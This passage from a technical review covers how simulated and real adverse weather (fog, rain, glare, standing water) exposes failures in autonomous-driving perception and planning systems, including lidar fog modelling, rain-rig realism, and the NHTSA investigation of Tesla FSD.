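| Dense traffic | 70 | 26 | 71 | 63 |

The drop from 100% to 36% overstates the effect of the weather on a single agent, because the scores for training weathers come from a version trained in every kind of weather, while the scores for new weathers come from the retrained version. Even so, the retrained agent's success rate was strikingly low for roads with no other vehicles.

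The same agent completed every drive in the test weathers of an older CARLA benchmark. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, the test weathers in NoCrash differ much more from the training weathers, particularly in how the sun reflects off the ground. A tester who ran only the older benchmark would have concluded that the agent handled new weather perfectly.

A search based on time to collision could also miss this failure, because a car that stops on an empty road never gets close to anything and so gets an excellent safety score. The search could find such failures only if its score penalized unfinished routes or unnecessary stops, as ANTI-CARLA's definition of failure does.

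### Standing water and friction

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, varied road friction separately from the visible weather. The system they tested used a camera and SSD MobileNet, a small detector that is now several years old, to decide when to brake. It encountered another vehicle on a collision course at a T-junction in CARLA.

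The researchers varied friction, fog density, fog distance, rain, standing water, wetness, cloud and wind, with six levels of each. They compared choosing levels at random with "situation coverage", which favours the levels that earlier tests have used least. Each method produced 30 crashes in 100 drives.

The crash rate rose with the amount of standing water but was about the same at every level of friction. CARLA's puddles don't affect grip, so the water must have caused crashes through the camera image. Tahir and Alexander attribute the crashes to visual noise that kept the detector from recognising the other vehicle. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent made the opposite error when reflections on the ground led it to detect a vehicle that did not exist.

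Slippery roads are still dangerous despite the friction result. A car at 30 km/h needs 5 metres to brake to a stop when the friction is 0.7 and 36 metres when it is 0.1, according to the braking part of the stopping-distance formula above, s² / (250·f). But friction makes no difference if the car never brakes, and the tested car often failed to detect the other vehicle in time. In some drives, the other vehicle turned into it and the crash was unavoidable. A car with better perception would brake in more of these situations, so friction would account for more of its remaining crashes.

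The experiment was also too small to detect anything but a large effect of friction. Its 100 drives were split across six friction levels, or about 17 drives per level, so a crash rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

The rise with standing water appeared again in three more sets of 100 drives, in which the researchers deliberately added faults to the car's software. These sets are weaker confirmation than independent ones would be, because they reused the same random seeds and therefore the same 100 situations. If the drives with deep puddles happened to include the hardest junction manoeuvres, all four sets would show the same misleading rise.

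### The search results side by side

The table below combines these results with those of earlier sections. It includes some tests that tried fixed weathers instead of searching.

| Study | System | Sensors | Conditions varied | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norden and colleagues, 2019 | Openpilot | Camera | Sun altitude by day, cloud, rain, standing water | Rain and direct sun, with a typical rain failure twice as likely |
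| Toromanoff and colleagues, 2019 | Reinforcement learning agent | Camera | Fixed test weathers | Sun reflecting off the ground |
| Cho and Behl, 2020 | Apollo | Camera, lidar, radar | Time of day, rain, fog, wetness | Maximum fog, which made the car stop |
| Fremont and colleagues, 2020 | TaxiNet | Camera | Time of day, cloud, rain | Dark cloud in the morning, clear sky in the afternoon |
| Tahir and Alexander, 2021 | Car with SSD MobileNet | Camera | Friction, fog, rain, water, cloud, wind | Standing water |
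| Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2022 | Learning by Cheating | Camera | Cloud, rain, sun altitude by day | Heavy rain and dusk |
| Lu and colleagues, 2023 | Apollo | Camera, lidar, radar | Recorded rain and clear sky, morning and evening | No clear difference |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Car with YOLOv5s | Camera | Five settings, including rain and fog | Rain and fog |
| Beck and colleagues, 2024 | Openpilot | Camera | Sun altitude and azimuth, fog | Sun behind and to the right; dense fog |
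| Guo, 2025 | Two detectors | Camera | Fog, rain, wet road, light | Wet and rainy nights; daytime fog for the COCO detector |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2026 | Five detectors | Camera | Cloud, rain, fog, sun altitude and azimuth | Dense fog and darkness |

Most of the studies that varied fog found it among the worst conditions, with Guo's weather-trained detector the main exception. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that CILRS, a camera-only driving policy from 2019, also did badly in fog. In CARLA, CILRS appears to have completed about 52% of its drives in heavy fog and 55% in nighttime glare in the town where it had trained, and about 48% and 51% in a new town. A module that adds thermal-style information to the camera image apparently raised all four figures above 91%.

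The studies also agree that sunlight can cause failures without shining into the camera. The aircraft's shadow caused errors in TaxiNet, roadside shadows probably did the same in openpilot, and reflections stopped Toromanoff and colleagues' agent. All three effects depend on the sun's direction as well as its height, and they can be worst under a clear sky, which testers often treat as the easy baseline.

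The studies disagree most about rain. It was prominent in the failures of openpilot and Learning by Cheating, but it affected Vassilev and colleagues' detectors less than fog and darkness did. Much of this disagreement comes from which conditions each search varied. Neither Norden and colleagues nor Ramakrishna and colleagues included fog or night, so their tests compared rain with fewer other conditions. Tahir and Alexander did not vary the sun, so their search could not have identified glare or darkness as the worst condition.

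The ranking also depends on the units of the settings. Suppose a detector loses 0.4 metres of range for each point of fog and 0.2 metres for each point of rain. Fog then looks twice as harmful over CARLA's scale of 0 to 100. But if a fog setting of 30 is as rare on real roads as a rain setting of 90, the detector loses 12 metres in that fog and 18 metres in that rain, so rain looks more harmful. Comparing equally rare levels of fog and rain would be fairer than comparing equal numbers on the simulator's scales.

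None of these studies used real weather frequencies to measure each condition's share of crashes. Norden and colleagues came closest because they used a base distribution, but they made up the weather frequencies in it.

### Newer driving models

Some of the systems above are several years old, and newer designs produce yet another ranking. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested models that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. Four of the systems in the table below use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text, in this case describing where the car should go next. UniAD and VAD have no language component.

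The researchers started from recordings of real drives in the nuScenes data set and altered the images to imitate darkness, excessive brightness, snow, fog and rain at three levels of severity. For each of 5,689 moments, a model planned the next 3 seconds, and the researchers checked whether that path would have hit anything. The table gives the percentage of collisions, averaged over the three levels:

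| Model | Unaltered | Dark | Bright | Snow | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| DriveVLM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras, lidar and radar | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

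Snow, which CARLA cannot simulate, was the worst condition for UniAD and VAD. Darkness was the worst for both versions of RoboDriveVLM. With only cameras, RoboDriveVLM had fewer collisions in snow than in fog or darkness. OpenEMMA did about equally badly in every condition. All the models faced the same alterations, so these differences come from the models and not the choice of weather.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-based models are more robust, because their collision rates rise by a smaller proportion when the data is altered. Fog raises UniAD's collision rate to more than four times its normal level, and DriveVLM's to one and a half times. But DriveVLM's normal rate was twice UniAD's. UniAD still had fewer collisions than DriveVLM in darkness, and VAD had fewer than DriveVLM in both darkness and fog. OpenEMMA looks the most robust by proportional change, but it had the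 most collisions on unaltered data.

A condition's effect on perception can differ from its effect on crash risk here too. The researchers also measured how far each planned path was from the one the human driver took. UniAD's average error was similar in darkness (0.84 metres) and brightness (0.82 metres), but brightness caused about 50% more collisions.

The figures have wide margins of error. A collision rate of 0.13% corresponds to about 7 of the 5,689 moments, and moments from the same drive resemble each other. The difference between DriveVLM's rates in snow (0.49%) and darkness (0.50%) is too small to be meaningful. The researchers also rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from published papers, using the same language model as RoboDriveVLM. The tests were not closed-loop, so they didn't measure whether a model would recover from a mistake or make it worse.

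### Why the ranking depends on the sensors

A camera depends on outside light. Darkness leaves it with too little, a low sun floods part of the image, and fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but fog and spray from other vehicles' tyres weaken its pulses and reflect some of the light back, which creates false points where the road is clear.

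Automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely affects them. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so they weaken the signal more. Darkness and glare do not affect radar, but it gives only a coarse picture and cannot detect the lettering on a stop sign or the colour of a traffic light.

A vehicle with all three sensors can therefore still fail in weather that impairs cameras if the task requires a camera, as Apollo did when fog hid the traffic light. Apollo's collision rate was about the same in rain and clear weather in Lu and colleagues' tests, where the danger came from other road users.

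Liao and colleagues' two versions of RoboDriveVLM offer a more direct comparison. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the planned path and the human driver's:

| Sensors | Unaltered | Dark | Bright | Snow | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

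Fog added 19 centimetres to the error with cameras only, but 2 centimetres with cameras, lidar and radar. The researchers calculated how fog would degrade the lidar data, by removing, shifting and adding points, rather than measuring it in real fog. They also added lidar and radar together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

The extra sensors helped little in darkness, which added 18 centimetres to the error when the model used them and 22 when it used only cameras. They should have helped most there, because lidar doesn't need daylight and the researchers left its data unchanged in the dark scenes. The model had apparently learned to rely on the cameras even when they showed little.

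Another version of the model adapted itself using 32 sample scenes before the test. It planned a path from the cameras alone, the lidar alone and all the sensors together, then trained on the plan it had rated most probable. This lowered its error in darkness from 0.57 to 0.50 metres and its collision rate from 0.25% to 0.19%. Openpilot's rule for combining camera and radar had a similar weakness, because it could rely on the camera even when the radar was right.

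## 2024–2026: Whether simulated rain, fog and glare stand for real ones

Almost all of these failures and rankings come from weather that was computer-rendered or added to recorded images. A search is especially vulnerable to errors in that weather because it moves towards anything that makes the driving software fail, including the simulator's mistakes. If a simulator makes wet asphalt too reflective, for example, a search will keep returning to that fault, whereas random tests will hit it only occasionally.

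Suppose a vehicle would really fail under 0.1% of the possible weather settings, and the simulator renders another 1% so poorly that the software fails there only in simulation. Those false failures add one percentage point to the failure rate in random tests, but a search that finds every failure returns ten false ones for each real one. In the 2020 study of adversarial generators, for example, the detector usually missed a roughly modelled car but not a detailed one.

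### Failures as candidates

The usual reply is that a failure found in simulation is only a candidate, which the tester still has to confirm. The search remains useful because a company can check 50 candidates on a test track, but not 100,000 combinations of settings. Confirmation can proceed from cheap checks to expensive ones:

1. Repeat the drive with the same settings, to rule out chance.
2. Change the weather to clear and keep everything else. If the car still crashes, the weather was not necessary for the crash.
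3. Run the scene in another simulator, or with a more detailed model of the sensors.
4. Find recordings of real drives in similar weather, or stage the scene with a real car.
5. Check that the software makes the same mistake as in the simulation, such as losing the car ahead.

Most of the searches described so far stopped at the first or second step. A tester who can't stage every candidate can stage a random sample. If 12 of 20 recur, about 60% of the search's findings are real, with a margin of error of 21 percentage points.

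These checks catch only false alarms. A simulator can also fail to reproduce real failures, and a search within it will never find those. To detect them, the tester has to recreate the conditions of known real-road failures in the simulator and count how many recur.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers such candidates. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, a subject called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). For example, it applies when a working camera's software cannot pick out a grey car in fog, but not when the camera is cracked.

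The standard distinguishes a weakness in the system from the circumstances that expose it, which it calls triggering conditions. In this example, the weakness is the detector's poor performance at low contrast, the triggering condition is fog with a grey car ahead, and the hazardous behaviour is a failure to brake. Fog, dust and a dirty windscreen may all expose the same weakness, so a developer who fixes only the response to fog may leave the system prone to failure in the other conditions.

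ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where and when it may drive. They must also look for unknown ones, for example by searching simulated weather. If a simulator error causes a failure in that search and the developer mistakes it for a real one, the developer may forbid the car to drive in harmless weather or retrain its software on unrealistic images.

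To satisfy the standard, the developer must list triggering conditions and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends partly on how often those conditions occur, so the developer again needs a base distribution for weather.

### Fog that reaches the lidar

CARLA's weather settings change only the camera image, so tests in its simulated fog can miss failures of vehicles that rely on lidar. In *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) added to CARLA a physical model of how laser pulses travel through fog. Their platform, AutoSVT, has no equivalent model for rain.

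Fog weakens a pulse on its way to an object and again on its way back. The share of the pulse's strength that survives is

e^(−2αR),

where R is the distance to the object and α is the rate at which the fog weakens light. AutoSVT calculates α from the visibility V as ln 20 / V, which makes V the distance over which light loses 95% of its strength. When visibility is 50 metres, an object 20 metres away returns 9% of what it would return in clear air. An object 50 metres away returns 0.25%.

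The droplets also reflect some of the pulse back to the sensor. The returning signal has two peaks, one from the fog and one from the object, and AutoSVT records the distance of the stronger one. If the fog's peak is stronger, the object loses a point and a false point appears near the car, where there is no object. Raising the attenuation rate of CARLA's own lidar cannot produce this effect, because it only weakens and removes points.

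Where the false points appear depends on the surroundings. On open ground they form a ring around the car. A nearby building prevents them on that side of the car, because the wall's reflection is stronger than the fog's. When the car drives uphill, many of its forward beams point into open air, and the false points gather directly ahead.

Li and colleagues ran three driving systems that combine cameras with lidar through eight traffic scenarios, ten times each. The table gives the share of runs that Interfuser, the system also used to test EpiTESTER, passed:

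| Type of fog | Clear air | Visibility 200 metres | Visibility 50 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own | 82.5% | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| AutoSVT's | not applicable | 68.8% | 50.0% |

With CARLA's own fog, the drop in Interfuser's pass rate from clear air to 50 metres of visibility could easily be chance (z is about 1 by the formula used earlier for neighbourhood search), so a tester using ordinary CARLA would have concluded that fog hardly affected it. The gap between CARLA's fog and AutoSVT's at 50 metres is much harder to attribute to chance, with a z of 3.4. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent, but even if the 80 runs carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, z would be 2.4. Another of the systems, TF++, passed 57.5% of runs in CARLA's densest fog and 41.3% in AutoSVT's.

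Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar data, because Interfuser was trained in CARLA, whose lidar contains no false points from fog. Software trained on foggy lidar data might show a smaller effect. Guo's weather-trained camera detector similarly performed better in fog than the one trained on everyday photographs.

### Crashes that appeared with the new fog

The researchers then searched for failures of Apollo with visibility fixed at 30 metres. They equate this with a fog density of 80 in CARLA, whose documentation does not define that setting in physical terms.

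In one drive, Apollo detected a slower vehicle from far away. As Apollo changed lanes and approached, the vehicle entered the ring of false points, and Apollo stopped detecting it and hit it. In another drive, false points at the mouth of a tunnel merged with the stone wall beside it, and Apollo treated them as a large obstacle and stopped for a long time. Apollo also hit a vehicle on an uphill road, where the false points lay straight ahead, and a pedestrian who crossed while Apollo was turning right. In clear weather, Apollo did not hit the pedestrian.

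Autoware, another open-source driving system, did so badly that the researchers stopped testing it. It misclassified fog as obstacles whenever visibility fell below 100 metres.

The paper's explanation for one of Apollo's collisions is doubtful. Apollo hit a truck in fog but avoided the collision when the air was clear or a shorter vehicle replaced the truck. Li and colleagues attribute this to false points 4.5 to 4.7 metres above the ground, which they say is the height of taller vehicles such as fire engines and SUVs. But most European countries limit trucks to a height of 4 metres, and SUVs are usually under 2 metres tall.

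AutoSVT may also overstate the effect of fog, because it keeps only the strongest reflection of each pulse. Many automotive lidars can report two or more, which would let the software keep the truck's reflection as well as the fog's. The study reports no comparison with a lidar in real fog, so the failures it found have passed the third step above, a more detailed sensor model, but not the fourth.

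### Failures caused by the clock

A simulator can also create failures by running slower than real time. Detailed scenes can take so long to render that one simulated second takes two real seconds. If the driving software uses the computer's ordinary clock, it sends twice as many commands per simulated second as it would on the road. When Li and colleagues ran Apollo this way, many of its throttle commands had no effect.

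This could easily be mistaken for a weather failure. If heavy rain takes longer to render than clear sky, the timing gets worse in rain, and the driving may too. The researchers fixed this by intercepting Apollo's requests for the time and returning the simulator's time. Commands and responses then matched, with a delay of one time step. Norden and colleagues had done the same for openpilot by changing its code.

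### A fourfold gain in 100 tests

AutoSVT searches by simulated annealing, which changes a scenario at random, keeps any change that makes it more dangerous, and sometimes keeps one that makes it safer. The score to minimize is

O = −(c₁ · (n_fp + n_fn + n_fog) / n_frame + c₂ / d_min).

Here n_fp is the number of false detections, n_fn is the number of missed objects, n_fog is the number of frames in which another road user is among the false points, n_frame is the total number of frames, and d_min is the smallest distance to another road user. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the two parts. In the standard form of annealing, the search accepts a change that raises O by ΔO with probability e^(−ΔO/T), where T is called the temperature. For a rise of 0.5, this probability is 61% when T is 1 and 0.7% when T is 0.1. The search lowers T as it goes, so it explores widely at first and later rarely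 accepts changes that raise O.

Each change can add a road user, alter its type or speed, or adjust the sun's altitude and the water on the road. Five rules of thumb from the researchers' earlier experiments guide the choice. One is to use small road users, because lidar detects them poorly in fog. In the paper's example, the search starts with an empty right turn, adds a car, changes noon to night, slows the car and then replaces it with a smaller one, which Apollo hits.

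In 100 simulations of Apollo, this search found about four times as many failures as DriveFuzz, an earlier method that also mutates scenarios. Both methods used the same fog, and the figure is an average over three rounds. The researchers checked every failure by hand to remove false ones.

The comparison is weak evidence about simulated annealing itself. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the five rules and to AutoSVT's ability to change the models of other vehicles, which DriveFuzz lacked. The 100 simulations do not include the experiments that produced those rules. Since the fog never changed, the study also doesn't show how well the method searches over fog.

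### Artificial rain on a test track

Some testers drive a car or place a sensor under rows of nozzles that spray real water. This avoids relying on computer-generated rain, but the spray may not resemble natural rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* by Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sets out a way to measure how closely the two match.

The stated intensity of a facility's simulated rain is often wrong. The paper cites measurements from CARISSMA, a German facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. Rain of the same intensity can also affect a sensor differently, because many small drops scatter light differently from a few large ones. In one earlier experiment, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain increased, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to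 a change of nozzles.

Xia and colleagues measured the facility's rain, on its drizzle setting, at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. At each point, a laser instrument counted the drops and sorted them into 32 size classes and 32 speed classes. They compared the results with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain recorded over a year in Zhengzhou, China. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. The artificial rain had too many small, slow drops.

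The method evaluates the straight paths along which a car could drive through the spray. It has four steps:

1. At each point on the path, average the grids of natural rain with nearly the same intensity.
2. Give the point a realism score, which is high if its grid resembles that average. Deduct for kinds of drop that do not occur in the natural rain.
3. Calculate the natural rainfall that the whole path represents, its "equivalent rainfall", as Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where R is the intensity at a point and the weight w is its realism score.
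4. Attach a margin of uncertainty. Widen it if the drops are unrealistic or if a lidar's measurements differ from those in natural rain.

If one point has rainfall of 8 millimetres an hour and a realism of 0.6, and another has 14 and 0.2, the equivalent rainfall is 9.5. This is below the plain average of 11 because the more realistic point counts three times as much.

For the lidar check, the researchers placed a dummy 20 metres from the sensor. They compared the number of laser points on it and their average strength with RainSense, a set of 728 recordings in natural rain made with the same type of lidar and dummy. The six paths came out as follows:

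| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

Xia and colleagues prefer paths IV and VI to the others, but both have realism scores below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Realistic drops did not guarantee a realistic effect on the sensor. Path V has the most realistic drops, yet the lidar recorded far more points on the dummy there than in natural rain of similar intensity.

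The case for path VI is weaker than the table suggests. Path VI lies between IV and V, and the researchers estimated its rain by interpolating between them. Averaging two uneven paths tends to produce a smoother one, which could explain part of path VI's narrow margin. A conventional measure of evenness, which ignores drop sizes and lidar, also favoured IV and VI, so the more elaborate method did not change the choice. The researchers acknowledge that the lidar data cannot independently test the method, because those data help to set the margins.

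The experiment covered one facility at one setting, and the natural rain never exceeded 20 millimetres an hour, so it gives no reference for downpours. Computer-generated rain is further from matching natural rain, since CARLA's rain setting has no physical unit or distribution of drop sizes. A developer can still compare how far away a detector recognises the same object in simulated and natural rain. Xia and colleagues describe an earlier steering study that ran one control system in CARLA and on a real road and checked how closely its outputs agreed, though it compared path tracking, not weather.

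### A full-size car with the sun in its camera

Glare is easier to test on a real road than fog or heavy rain because a low sun is predictable. *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) includes a road test in glare, although the researchers were mainly interested in smoother steering. Their 2019 Lexus RX 450h steered using a single front camera. One design used a neural network to turn the images directly into controls, and a second added a mathematical layer that pulls the car back towards the centre of its lane.

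Before the test, both designs were trained in VISTA, a simulator that builds new views from recordings of real drives. The recordings totaled about two hours, or 200,000 images, and covered different seasons, times of day and kinds of weather, so the training included real variations in light.

The researchers ran three trials at different times of day, and a person took over whenever the car left the road. Most interventions came in the trials between about 3 and 4 pm, when the sun most likely shone straight into the camera. Both designs failed most often at one sharp turn, where snow beside the road added reflections. In strong sunlight the steering swung from side to side, unlike at noon or in the evening.

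One version of the second design accounted for its own uncertainty about the car's position. In the trials that sunlight affected most, this version reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 1.29 metres to 0.84. Its average deviation in the simulator had been about 0.22, presumably also in metres. The simulated tests used random scenes rather than the same road in the same sun, so the difference can't be attributed to glare alone, but the simulator's average was a poor guide to the car's behaviour in the most difficult light.

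Three trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the worst spot combined direct sun, snow and a sharp bend. The car had more trouble there when the sun was low, which suggests that the bend alone was not the problem. To separate the sun's effect from the snow's, the researchers would have had to repeat the afternoon trials after the snow had melted.

The result supports the simulation findings that sunlight can cause failures and that the sun's direction matters. The 2019 openpilot search kept that direction fixed. It also scored scenarios only by time to collision, which could miss such failures.

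### The US investigation of Tesla

Crashes on public roads also provide evidence. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, and it uses only cameras to sense the road. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a car using FSD entered sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

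On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. This could provide the basis for seeking a recall, according to Transport Topics. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that the count had by then risen to nine crashes, still with one death. The number of vehicles has also grown, to an estimated 3,203,754, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which described the analysis as ongoing in October.

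The regulator is mainly asking whether FSD detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. In the crashes the regulator had reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Openpilot had shown the same kind of failure in simulated sunlight in 2019.

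Tesla stopped relying on radar from mid-2021 and introduced software to detect degraded camera vision. It began work on an update to that software in June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

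The latest official document found is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July that still refers to nine crashes. NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. It also requests the results of Tesla's tests and simulations. If Tesla has measured these detection and classification distances, a simulator of fog or glare ought to reproduce them.

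The nine crashes show that glare and airborne particles can contribute to failures of a camera-only system on real roads. They don't confirm any particular simulated failure, since no published search has tested FSD's response to the same scenes. They also don't give a failure rate, which would require the miles driven with FSD, a figure the regulator asks for in its letter. The regulator also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

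The crashes can't be used to rank the kinds of weather either. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. An investigation that uses this definition will collect more crashes in fog and glare than in rain.

Most weather searches score how close the vehicle comes to a collision. These scores do not distinguish a driver-assistance system that warns five seconds ahead from one that never warns. To address the regulator's question about warnings, a search could instead minimize the time between the first warning and the moment when the driver must act.

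### Generated video worlds

Some developers now generate driving scenes with neural networks instead of rendering them from three-dimensional models. These networks, often called world models, learn from large amounts of video to produce the next images of a scene. Users can usually change the weather by describing it in words.

NVIDIA's Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, from 2025, takes the layout of a driving scene, such as its lanes and vehicles, and generates videos of it in different weather and light, mainly to supply training data. NVIDIA's researchers added these videos to the training data for lane and object detectors and reported better results on real recordings. This shows that the videos are useful for training, but not that a detector that fails in generated fog would also fail in the corresponding real fog.

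In February 2026, Waymo announced its own world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates lidar data as well as camera images, and engineers can change the time of day, the weather, the road layout, or the car's actions. The announcement included examples, some showing weather that Waymo's cars would rarely encounter, but no measured comparison with real drives.

In both cases people request the weather in words. A search, in the sense used here, would use the results of each drive to choose the next request. That is possible in principle, but "light fog" and "dense fog" are coarser than a scale of 0 to 100, and the same words can produce different images each time. The safety score would then be noisy, and a tester would have to fix the network's random starting values to repeat a failure.

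These worlds can also be unrealistic, for a different reason. The network doesn't need a formula for how fog scatters light, but it can only imitate what its training videos contain, and footage of rare weather is scarce. A developer could test the realism of generated rain with two real recordings of one road, one in clear weather and one in rain. The network would add rain to the clear recording, and the developer would compare how far away the same detector recognises objects in the generated rain and in the real rain.
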